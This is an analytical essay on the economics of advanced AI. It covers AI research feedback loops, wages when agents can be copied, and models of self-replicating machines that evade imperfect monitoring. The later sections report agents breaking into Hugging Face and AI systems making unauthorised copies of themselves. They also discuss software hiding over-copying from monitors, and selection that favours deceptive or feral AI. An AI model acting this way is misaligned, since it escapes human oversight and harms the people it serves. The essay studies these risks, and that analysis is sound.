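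Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear gain from using AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since said that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, which gives a loop gain of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated. If Claude only doubled the engineers' productivity, the loop gain would be 0.28. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has been increasing, and an average over 16 points would hide any recent rise.

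Naam thinks the loop is further from sustaining itself. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which means its current gain is 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' formula would give the same range if Claude had made engineers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

Newer evidence comes from a review of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. Scores on the company's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Noahpinion reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's estimate includes unreleased models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI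 in 2027* that, based on the public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

The pace of progress can almost double without a runaway loop. If other inputs kept growing as before, a loop gain of g makes progress 1/(1−g) times as fast, the same multiplier as in the growth model. A pace 1.9 times as fast then implies a loop gain of 0.47, or 0.38 if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration. The confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.64. The result is close to the estimate from the engineers' survey, although the two methods use different data. The conversion is rough. It overstates the gain if Anthropic was also increasing the compute for its agents faster than before, and understates it if the speed-up had not yet had its full effect on the loop.

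METR worked from internal data and staff interviews for about 11 weeks, so it had better evidence than any previous outsider. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. However, the estimate is for "well specified tasks", the kind agents do best. METR also saw no sign of major bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't use the finding to settle the dispute over compute for experiments. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know by how much.

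### Whether the loop will strengthen

People who expect a runaway loop can accept that its gain is now below one, because they think it is rising. In METR's interviews and informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these estimates were accurate and covered all research effort, the doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than 4.5 points higher. But such answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) itself had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

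The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that in mathematics AI systems went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems within a few years because computers could check their answers and give them thousands of rounds of practice. He thinks AI research can be checked and practised in the same way. He also estimates that each automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, since it would think about ten times as fast and never stop. Some evidence supports the view that skills improve quickly once a computer can check them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

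Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed mainly at the parts of research that are hard to check, such as choosing what to test and knowing when to start again. However, the AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts. A reviewer that could reliably recognise good research could also be used to train agents to do it, which would support Patel's argument. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

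In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a September 2026 paper, Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others said they expected the loop, in which AI helps to build better AI, to strengthen. Forecasters have been too cautious about this before. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But AI progress can also accelerate for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

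A stronger loop might also weaken again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Once the robot has picked the fruit it can reach, it is of little further use until somebody builds a taller one. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose two steps of training each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that step's compute to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient, and the other step then limits further gains. Companies can also interrupt the loop, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

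A self-sustaining loop in AI research might still do little for most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, which are all the loop needs, from the broad ones that raise economic output. Software and mathematics could therefore advance quickly while agents improved slowly at work that depends on experience or on data nobody has collected. Narrow progress might eventually lead to broader progress, for instance if agents discovered how to learn a new job from a few examples. Until it did, even a loop gain above one in AI research would not show that runaway growth in the wider economy was imminent.

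## Wages and prices when labour can be copied

Whether prices and wages would settle is a separate question from whether growth would run away. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a market for agents could never reach equilibrium. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. He then points out that two well-tested economic principles lead to opposite conclusions about its price.

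When a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value. If agents are like people in this respect, their work will stay expensive however many of them there are. If they are more like manufactured products, their work will become cheap, because growing demand may raise a product's price for a while, but manufacturers then expand production, learn from experience and end up selling it for less.

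Byrnes thinks that anyone who accepts both principles has to expect explosive growth. While agents' work is expensive, making more agents is hugely profitable. While it is cheap, finding new uses for it is hugely profitable, and agents can look for those uses themselves. Either way, the economy grows by far more than 100% a year. This contradicts a third principle, that economies do not grow that fast. He calls this a trilemma because nobody can consistently hold all three principles, and he gives up the one about growth.

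The argument depends on the two principles, which together assume that extra agents always find valuable work and that nothing needed to make or run an agent runs short. As in the growth model above, a fixed input or a task that only people can do would weaken both principles.

### A settled price in a growing market

In the discussion under his post, Byrnes writes that the market for agents has no equilibrium. He contrasts it with the market for socks. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, the price would rise, factories would expand, and the price would return to normal. Demand for agents, however, would have grown again by the time supply caught up, and both would keep growing until solar cells and factories covered the Earth. He repeated the claim in August 2025, citing as a precedent humanity's growth from a few thousand people to 8 billion without running out of things to do.

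However, economists routinely analyse equilibria that grow, and a market's price can settle while the market keeps expanding. Suppose an hour of an agent's work costs $1 to supply, and total spending on agents doubles every year. Producers expand faster when they earn more, and each dollar of profit per hour adds 100 percentage points to supply's annual growth rate. At a price of $2, supply doubles every year, as spending does, so the price stays at $2. If a shortage pushes the price to $3, supply triples over the next year while spending doubles, and the price returns to $2. This path is stable in the sense defined earlier, even though the number of agents keeps growing.

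Byrnes is still right that the price depends on which curve moves faster. If producers responded twice as strongly to profit, the price would settle at $1.50. It might also swing for years if producers had to wait for new chip factories. One of his readers adds that the two principles may not conflict, because they measure price differently. A chip can become cheaper as a share of the whole economy and still cost as much as its work is worth.

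### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson works out where wages would settle if workers could be copied. His workers are "uploads", computer models of particular human brains, which he later called "ems". He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She would agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to repay a loan for its new brain and body and still find its life worth living. As long as contract lawyers earn more than that, more copies are worth making. Most uploads might refuse to be copied, but a few willing ones could fill the whole market, and the wage would fall to the lowest that any one of them would accept.

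That minimum would fall. Lenders would prefer capable uploads who were willing to work for very little, because they would be the most likely to repay, and those uploads would multiply. Wages could eventually reach subsistence, the level below which a copy cannot pay for its own upkeep. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would be the hardware rent, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to attract a second upload to compete.

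In the book, the economy doubles every few weeks. Hanson bases this on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods, and on history. According to Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), the moves from foraging to farming and from farming to industry each made growth more than a hundred times faster, and another such step would bring a doubling every month or less. Econlib (2016) objected that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence that so extraordinary a claim needs. Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and factories cannot duplicate everything in an economy within weeks. But the wage prediction does not depend on the growth rate, only on people being able to keep making copies as long as doing so is profitable.

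Hanson's scenario describes in detail an equilibrium in which another copy would not earn enough at the going wage to cover its costs. If someone withdrew a copy, the wage would rise until replacing it became profitable. Hanson also works out how cities, law, finance and families would fit together at that wage, assuming competitive markets and little regulation. The historical pattern suggests that the era would last only a year or two, but a typical em (brain emulation) thinks 1,000 times faster than a human and would experience it as one or two thousand years.

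In this equilibrium, humans could no longer earn wages, so anyone without savings or support would be badly off. Humans who owned shares or land would get rich quickly. The ems would work most of the time, in comfortable virtual surroundings and without hunger or illness, and most would be temporary copies that end after one short task. Hanson thinks most would be glad to exist. But he also argues that competition would select minds that value life even when it is hard, so their contentment would be weak evidence that their lives were good.

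AI agents need not want wages at all. Their owners only have to cover the cost of running them, so wages could fall below the lowest amount an upload would accept.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming copied people. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every valuable kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute will grow without limit. He divides work into bottleneck tasks, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary tasks, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

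Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck tasks, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back growth. They may leave some supplementary tasks to people. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before automation, people and computers multiplied each other's output. Now a person adds to the total just as a few more chips would, and earns the value of those chips.

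Suppose $2 of compute can do an hour of somebody's work. Firms will not pay a person much more than $2 for that hour. If the wage fell to $1, firms would hire people to save on compute until the wage rose again, so it stays near $2. The wage therefore follows the price of compute, rising to $4 if a chip shortage doubles that price and falling to $1 if the price halves. Supplementary work that firms leave to people pays less than the compute to replace it would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it too.

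A worker whose hourly wage falls from $2 to $1 is not necessarily poorer. If automated farms and kitchens also halve the price of a meal, the wage buys as many meals as before. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute measured in goods settles at a constant level, and wages settle with it. But if land is scarce and a room still costs $500 a month, the worker has to work 500 hours to rent it instead of 250. A better algorithm for one job would also hurt the people who do that job, because it would halve their wage without halving most prices.

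Restrepo shows that workers as a group cannot earn less than they did before AGI. If they did, they could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. This proof assumes that skill and compute are the only scarce resources. As he acknowledges, it fails if the zone must compete with the automated economy for land or energy. The result concerns total wages, so some professions can lose while others gain.

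Because output keeps growing with compute and wages do not, labour's share of income falls towards zero, though this could take a while. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these figures, 8 billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the compute of all computers combined, so computer capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. The share would fall much sooner if agents needed far less compute than a brain. Byrnes guesses that a superhuman AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour to run at today's prices.

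In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as compute, or somewhat faster if agents also do research, so growth does not accelerate without limit. If compute grew at 30% a year and new ideas became harder to find at the rate Jones and Tonetti assume, output would grow at 40% a year. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, which leaves out the feedback loop that Byrnes's argument relies on, in which agents' earnings pay for more chips.

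Wages can reach these levels gradually or abruptly. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only once it is profitable, and workers move gradually to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, wages can change suddenly. People might earn $60 an hour because a bottleneck task needs them, then $2 once an agent masters the last task only they could do. The shock would be severe for them, but it would not keep growing, because their pay would then stay close to the cost of compute.

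### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the years before full automation. In the model, every task is necessary and some tasks take more compute to automate than others. Automation displaces workers, but it also raises output and leads firms to invest in more machines. The added output and machines make the remaining human work scarcer and better paid.

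A small version of their model shows how much depends on investment. Take one unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half. In the tasks that machines can do, a unit of machinery does as much as a unit of labour. The wage then changes as follows:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 9 units of machinery | Wage with 99 units of machinery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
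| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 67% | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 30.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With 9 units of machinery, the wage peaks when machines can do about two thirds of the tasks. When they can do 90%, the wage is back to its starting level, even though a tenth of the tasks still need people, because there are now enough people for those tasks and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. With 99 units, people are still scarce at 90% and earn thirty times as much as they do with 9 units. Output never falls as machines become able to do more tasks. With 9 units, it rises from 6.2 at the wage peak to 10 at 90%. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also found that wages can rise while computers do only a few jobs and fall once they do most of them.

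Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, some human tasks are always too complex to automate, and wages rise forever at about the pace of the past century. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do everything within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Growth becomes about ten times faster, especially in the five-year case, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once firms have built enough machinery to make workers scarce again.

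*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) emphasises that the scenarios differ mainly in how complex human tasks are, which Korinek and Suh assume. They took their timelines for AGI from an estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a reason to expect investment to fall behind the growth in AI agents. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be extremely difficult. Agents could multiply until they crowded the existing infrastructure, and each additional worker would then produce less. Korinek and Suh likewise find that scarce minerals or other fixed inputs worsen the outlook for wages.

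They also find that slower automation could bring workers significant gains, but with growing losses of output. Hanson opposed delaying uploads because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, making the eventual transition more sudden. In the small model above, delay helps only if firms use the time to build machinery, and even then wages still fall at full automation.

### Comparative advantage

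Some economists think people would keep well-paid work even if agents were better at everything. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that workers gain by specialising in tasks that require them to give up the least other work. A brilliant engineer may also be the fastest worker on an assembly line, but an hour there is an hour she can't spend on engineering. A slower person with no better use for the time can therefore get the assembly job.

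If agents are scarce and an hour of an agent's engineering is worth $50, using one for assembly costs $50 an hour in lost engineering, so a factory will pay a person $20 an hour to do the same work. If anyone can supply another hour of an agent's time for $2, firms add agents until an extra hour of engineering is worth only $2. An agent on the assembly line then also costs $2 an hour, and a person doing the same work can't charge more. The person still has a job because of comparative advantage, but it pays 90% less.

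The economist Noah Smith states this condition explicitly in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, arguing that people could keep good jobs if something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting the number of humans. Tabarrok replies that AI will never be infinite or costless. But to undercut people, AI only has to cost less than keeping a person alive. Charles Dillon argues in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that comparative advantage guarantees neither enough jobs for everyone who wants one nor pay above any particular level.

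Tabarrok's historical evidence is stronger. By his account, workers have received 50% to 60% of output for at least 200 years, although machines took over nearly all the work people did in 1800. Automation made people richer, so they bought more of everything. It also created new tasks and gave each worker more equipment. Tabarrok adds that less skilled workers have already faced competition from hundreds of millions of more capable people, and their incomes still rose.

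Byrnes accepts that an economy can employ both a better worker and a worse one, but argues that this reasoning fails when an employer can copy the better worker. He writes that a superintelligent chief executive would not pay more to hire a moody seven-year-old than to run another copy of itself. The historical record is not enough to settle the matter, because wages in the table above also rise while machines take over the first two thirds of tasks.

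Horses are a less comforting precedent. Tabarrok says in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that they were among the most common objections to his argument, because engines replaced them even though they must have had a comparative advantage in something. A reader in the discussion of *What about the horses* explains that this advantage did not save them because, wherever engines were even slightly better, manufacturers could add engines faster and more cheaply than breeders could add horses.

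### Work that people want from people, and income from capital

People may pay for some work because a human does it. Chess tournaments are still played mostly between humans, although no human can beat the best computers. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Restrepo doubts that the preference would last. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless system with perfect knowledge of them were as good as the best therapists in the world. If people do insist, no amount of compute can replace the therapist, so Restrepo's ceiling on wages does not apply to that job.

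Byrnes objects that jobs of this kind cannot by themselves support people, because somebody has to have the money to pay for them. Suppose people own no capital and spend a fifth of their income on one another's services and the rest on goods that agents make. If they spend $100, only $20 comes back as wages. When they spend that $20, $4 comes back, and soon almost nothing does. If they instead receive $100 a year from capital, their wages settle at $25 a year, a fifth of their $125 total income. These wages can keep rising as income from capital rises, however cheap compute becomes.

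Ownership therefore matters more than employment in these models. If shares grew with an economy that doubled every year, $1,000 in shares would become about $1 million in ten years, while a person who began with nothing and earned only a fixed wage would fall further behind. In 1994, Hanson advised people to spread their savings across many kinds of assets, and governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copies. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the income from it.

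All of this requires that people can keep what they own or vote themselves a share. Byrnes thinks people would probably do well if they could do either, but he expects AI to take over instead. Hanson argued that uploads would have little reason to seize human property if they lived and traded among humans, because a group that robs one minority has to worry about which minority will be next. That restraint depends on uploads having different interests and loyalties, so it would be much weaker among a million copies of one agent.

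## A market for machines that copy themselves

Hanson and Restrepo both assume that a copied worker does what its owner pays for. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes drop that assumption and let software influence how many copies of itself exist. They find that the market still reaches a stable state, but one in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

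### Hardware, electricity and software

Firms in the model use two inputs, hardware and electricity. They can turn their output into consumer goods or new hardware, and they need new hardware because production uses up the old. The supply of electricity is fixed. Consumers own the electricity and the firms, and spend their income on consumer goods.

To see how much hardware is worth having, let output be

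4HE/(H + E)

where H is hardware and E is electricity, fixed at 1. (The paper requires the first scrap of hardware to be infinitely productive. This formula doesn't, but that makes no difference here.) One unit of hardware gives 2 units of output. Half of that replaces the hardware and people consume the other half, which is the most they can get. Two units of hardware produce 2.67, which leaves 0.67 after replacement. Three units produce 3, and replacement takes all of it.

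When managers decide how to split output, competition leads to the best of these outcomes. A unit of hardware and a unit of electricity each cost the same as a unit of consumer goods, so a firm spends 2, produces 2 and breaks even.

Ely and Szentes then give software control of the split. Each machine is one unit of hardware plus a program with a fixed number, h. The program uses the first h units of output to copy the machine, including the program, and turns the rest into consumer goods. The firm decides only how much electricity the machine gets, and nobody can rewrite the program. In the efficient economy, every machine has h = 1, so it replaces itself once and then produces for consumers.

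The test of stability comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose copying errors leave a few machines with a slightly different h, too few to affect prices. The equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if no such change makes machines multiply faster than the normal ones, which replace themselves one for one.

### Transparent and opaque software

An altered machine might make 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of consumer goods, instead of one of each. If software is transparent, buyers can recognise this machine and the market can price it at zero. Its copies are then worthless, and a firm that gives it a unit of electricity pays 1 to make goods worth 0.9. Firms do better to leave it unplugged, so the alteration dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient equilibrium with such prices is evolutionarily stable. Transparency alone is not enough, however. If every type of machine sold for 1,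 the extra tenth of a copy would be worth as much as the goods it replaced, so firms would have no reason to unplug the altered machine and it would spread.

If software is completely opaque, all machines sell at the same price and firms give them the same amount of electricity. The altered type then has a loop gain of 1.1. Starting at one per thousand normal machines, it matches their number after about 73 generations, where a generation is the time a machine takes to make its replacement. This takes about ten weeks if a generation lasts a day, and 365 years if it lasts five years.

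Ely and Szentes ask only whether a rare alteration spreads, not what happens afterwards. If firms kept every machine running and shared the electricity equally, people would still consume 0.93 units after 60 generations. Consumption would then fall to 0.53 by the 73rd generation and 0.02 by the 80th, so consumers would notice very little until late. The normal machines would not have changed, but each would have barely enough electricity to replace itself. If firms could instead scrap the surplus and keep one unit of hardware running, this alteration would reduce consumption by only a tenth. Consumption would reach zero only after further alterations, each making more copies than the last.

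The model has just one other equilibrium, in which machines put everything into copying. There are three units of hardware, and each gets a third of a unit of electricity, enough for exactly one copy. A machine altered to make less than one copy dies out, and one altered to make more doesn't have enough electricity. With opaque software, this is the only stable equilibrium. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero, so people earn nothing from the electricity they own.

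### Precise but imperfect signals

In the case that Ely and Szentes consider most realistic, buyers see a signal equal to the number of copies a machine made plus a random error of at most a. A normal machine makes one copy, so its signal is between 1 − a and 1 + a. Because everyone expects machines to be normal, buyers pay the normal price for any copy whose parent's signal is in that range. They can tell that a machine makes too many copies only if its signal is above 1 + a.

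Suppose that firms respond to such a signal as harshly as possible and destroy all the machine's copies. The altered type still multiplies in each generation by at least

h · G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. This product equals 1 when h is 1. As h increases, the product changes at the rate

G(1 + a − h) − h · g(1 + a − h)

where g is the probability density of the error. The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from being caught more often. When h is barely above 1, the first term is close to 1 and the second is close to 0, because an error of almost the maximum size is extremely unlikely. A small enough alteration therefore always spreads. Its advantage in copying is proportional to its size, while the risk of detection shrinks faster than that. This is why, in the model, the efficient economy is unstable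 however small a is.

The proof requires g to fall smoothly to zero at the largest possible error. The table shows the results for two cases with a = 0.1. In one, the likelihood of an error falls steadily from a peak at zero, as the proof allows. In the other, all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely.

| Extra copies | Caught, if large errors are rare | Growth per generation | Caught, if all errors are equally likely | Growth per generation |
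|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 | 0.5% | 0.996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5% | 0.960 |
| 4% | 8% | 0.957 | 20% | 0.832 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.550 | 50% | 0.550 |

If all errors are equally likely, every altered type of machine becomes rarer, so the efficient economy can survive. If large errors are rare, slightly altered machines spread, but slowly. The fastest-spreading type makes about 1% more copies and gains 0.5% per generation on the normal machines. Starting from one per thousand, it would be as common as the normal machines after about 1,400 generations, compared with 73 for the opaque machine above. If the signals were ten times as precise, this would take about 138,000 generations. Good monitoring may therefore work for a very long time even where the theorem implies that it must eventually fail.

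The theorem also depends on buyers being certain that a machine is normal until a signal proves otherwise. Suppose a regulator destroyed the copies of every machine whose signal was in the top 1% for normal machines. Normal machines would lose 1% of their copies, which somebody would have to replace. But a machine that made 1% more copies would lose 2.9% of them and so fall behind. Competing firms would not do this on their own, because they would be destroying machines they believed to be good. The rule would fail if the alteration also changed the signal, for instance by making the machine underreport its copies.

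### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that nobody can redesign the machines. In the all-machine economy, hardware and electricity are free. An engineer who could build one machine with h = 1 and give it a full unit of electricity could produce, at no cost, a unit of consumer goods to sell every generation. The rewards for redesigning machines or recalling bad ones therefore rise as consumption falls. The bad equilibrium lasts only if people have lost the ability both to inspect software and to make software that does what they want.

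Exact inheritance matters because a 0.5% advantage has to last for hundreds of generations. If the developer reset 1% of copies to the original program in each generation, that advantage would become a disadvantage. Developers today normally start copies of a model from a stored master file, so a fault in one running copy is not passed on to new copies. Ely and Szentes offer a closer parallel in the use of AI to train other AI.

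Inheritance would be much less exact there, but that does not necessarily make the system safer. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels consider AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design, without relying on chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) adds that they could take in useful code from elsewhere, much as bacteria swap genes. Small changes might then be lost more easily, but large and useful ones could arise much faster.

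The fixed electricity supply limits the number of machines but does not cause the failure. Doubling the supply would double both economies. The efficient one would then have two units of hardware and two of consumption, while the other would have six units of hardware and still no consumption. Ely and Szentes let people keep control of the electricity, which they call a best case for humans. But a firm that can't tell which machines over-copy doesn't know which ones to unplug.

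The model has no regulator. Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be central and complete. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators first need a measurable threshold at which a system counts as evolvable enough to need control. They propose assessing the whole system around an AI model, because a model that cannot evolve alone might evolve once other software can copy, alter and select it. In Ely and Szentes's terms, a regulator also needs a signal, and the rule about the top 1% works only if the regulator knows what normal results look like.

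### Natural selection or domestication

Ely and Szentes's machines work for people and never compete with them directly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to go further. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that pressure on companies and armed forces will lead them to adopt agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power. Nobody has to intend this, because it is enough that AI systems differ and that some get copied more than others, as a summary of his argument, *AI and Evolution*, explains. Businesses change in the same way when they imitate successful competitors and unsuccessful businesses disappear. Hendrycks thinks the traits that spread will often be selfish, meaning that they help a system persist at the expense of others, whether or not it feels anything.

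The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems undergo selection but deny that selection must make them selfish. People decide which systems to keep, and they can plan ahead and select for docility and obedience. This resembles the domestication of dogs more than the evolution of wolves, and even ruthless competition between companies need not change that if customers want obedient products. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

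Müller and his co-authors make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) discusses their examples. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone designing them, although the programs were confined to the simulation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites coding agents, and the versions that do well on tests produce new ones. Müller and his co-authors think this is gradually moving towards an ecosystem scenario, but Boudry points out that people still choose the tests.

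They also disagree about what happens when thousands of people can copy and modify a model. Müller and his co-authors think this resembles ecology, because some users will select for engagement or for evading filters, even if the developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that domestication was never centralised either. Countless farmers and dog owners bred animals in different directions, and he argues that such variety makes it less likely that all the results converge on one dangerous type. He adds that if someone breeds a harmful system on purpose, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive. That is a fair point about the cause, but people would still be harmed.

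Ely and Szentes's model shows a more serious weakness in the comparison with domestication. Its firms are breeders of a kind, since they choose which machines to buy and how much electricity to give them. None of them wants machines that over-copy, but the trait spreads because they cannot see it well enough. Similarly, a breeder who chooses dogs only for their coats may end up with dogs that have slightly larger litters, because those dogs leave more puppies to choose from. People can control a trait through selection only if they recognise it and act on what they see.

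Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that as AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a badly bred dog affects few people, and breeders were not trying to rule out a single catastrophic failure.

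Boudry also cites evidence that, as companies have competed, their models have scored better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behaviour fits what people want. This suggests that developers select successfully for what the tests measure. However, like the signals in Ely and Szentes's model, better scores give little information about faults that the tests don't detect, and more thorough checking takes time and money.

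Müller and his co-authors argue that people bred domesticated animals for traits such as fur or milk, which do not help them escape control, but select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Boudry answers that chess programs became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about agents that write code and use the internet. Boudry's better argument is that intelligence does not automatically produce a drive to survive or dominate. He thinks somebody would have to program that drive, or blind selection would have to produce it over thousands of generations. Hidden over-copying needs no such drive, though, since one slightly wrong number in a program is enough to cause it in Ely and Szentes's model.

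Experiments can partly show how close AI is to reproducing without supervision. Müller and his co-authors cite some in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution, which also requires inherited differences and selection over generations, but say it makes a transition to evolution possible.

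Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Hackers and antivirus companies have fought one for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He notes that early humans were an exception, because they drove several large animal species to extinction, but he argues that feral AI would be different because it would have to compete with domesticated AI on the side of humans.

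Containment could still make the remaining systems harder to remove. Müller et al. compare containment to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria to multiply. Similarly, the imperfect monitoring in the table above eliminates large alterations and leaves small ones to spread.

### Competing with agents that only replicate

In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether agents that care about anything besides growth can compete with "locust-like" agents that use every resource to replicate. A common reason for optimism is that good agents can copy any strategy their rivals use. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants people to flourish can gather resources in the same way, then use them differently. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

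The assumption can fail against an agent that puts everything it gathers into growth. Suppose such an agent grows by 10% a round, while a rival that starts at the same size spends a little on other things and grows by 9%. After 100 rounds, the first is 2.5 times as large as the second, and after 1,000 rounds about 9,000 times as large. The rival can keep up only by postponing its other spending, possibly for ever. A normal machine in Ely and Szentes's model is at the same disadvantage because it makes consumer goods with output that it could use to copy itself.

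Carlsmith distinguishes this from an arms race in which both sides would prefer fewer weapons and could in principle agree to disarm. An agent that values growth itself gains nothing by agreeing to grow more slowly. He lists other possible handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, having to protect frail human bodies, and taking time to reflect.

He admits that such an extreme rival is a slightly unfair choice, since competition may never produce one. But he thinks there would be constant pressure in that direction, because valuing growth for its own sake may bring a small advantage. Ely and Szentes's result supports the idea that small steps that way could matter, at least where nobody can see them clearly.

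Being outgrown is less serious if the larger rival cannot take what others own. In the discussion after the talk, one reader gave a probability of perhaps 80% that defence has the advantage in space, because attacking a distant settlement takes a lot of resources, and estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. On Earth, secure property rights might offer similar protection. However, consumers in Ely and Szentes's model own all the electricity throughout, and it still ends up worth nothing to them.

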